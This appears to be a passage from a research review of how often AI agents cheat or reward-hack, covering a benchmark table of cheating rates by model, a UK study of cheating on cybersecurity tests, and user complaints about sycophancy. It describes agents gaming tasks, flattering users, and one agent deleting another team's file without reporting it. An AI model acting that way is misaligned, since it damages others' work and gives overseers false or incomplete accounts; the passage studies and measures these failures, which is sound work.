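Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work complain when a model cheats. The argument is convincing for a missing edit, which a programmer can see. It is less convincing for the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation, or for a migration that loses a customer's record months before anyone looks for it.

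### How often finished agents cheat

Outsiders can also test finished models, whatever their developers disclose. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which averages the cheating rate of each of 20 models over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

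| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small gaps mean little. A model that cheated on only one of the 25 scenarios would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on that scenario, and 4% if it cheated in all of them. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

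These rates can't show which training rewards prevent cheating, because the rewards behind each model aren't public. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could come from better judges, more audits, separate safety training or something else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them. Two Google models have rates of 8.0% and 62.8%, so knowing the developer isn't enough to predict the rate. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of real work, so a rate of 0.8% doesn't mean a model will cheat on eight of a company's next 1,000 tasks.

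The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same limit in an earlier study of cheating on cybersecurity tests. According to CyberScoop, its researchers found that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and suspected that training methods were responsible. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, with 475 runs each. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The study used older models and different tasks, so comparing it with Gray Swan's results wouldn't show whether cheating has become rarer.

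### Live evidence and controlled experiments

Most of the controlled experiments described earlier used policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them for hundreds of steps. The evidence from products involves larger models and real people, and it confirms that policies exploit human reactions outside the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because only one of the companies' reports, the hearts study, compares versions of a model that differ solely in the weight on a user signal.

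Even that study had no independent measure of how good the advice was. Liang and colleagues could compare their shoppers' ratings with the true value of each purchase. A company that records only hearts and return visits can't make this comparison, however many users it has.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI explained an update whose flattery users could see, and Cursor described hacks it had already fixed. Neither kind of report would include a hack that nobody noticed, so the published cases can't show how common such failures are.

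Users' complaints are a source of evidence that companies don't control. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 328 as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody can calculate rates from them without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. They also leave out failures that please the user. An accountant who liked an agent's advice and never learned that it was wrong would have no reason to complain.
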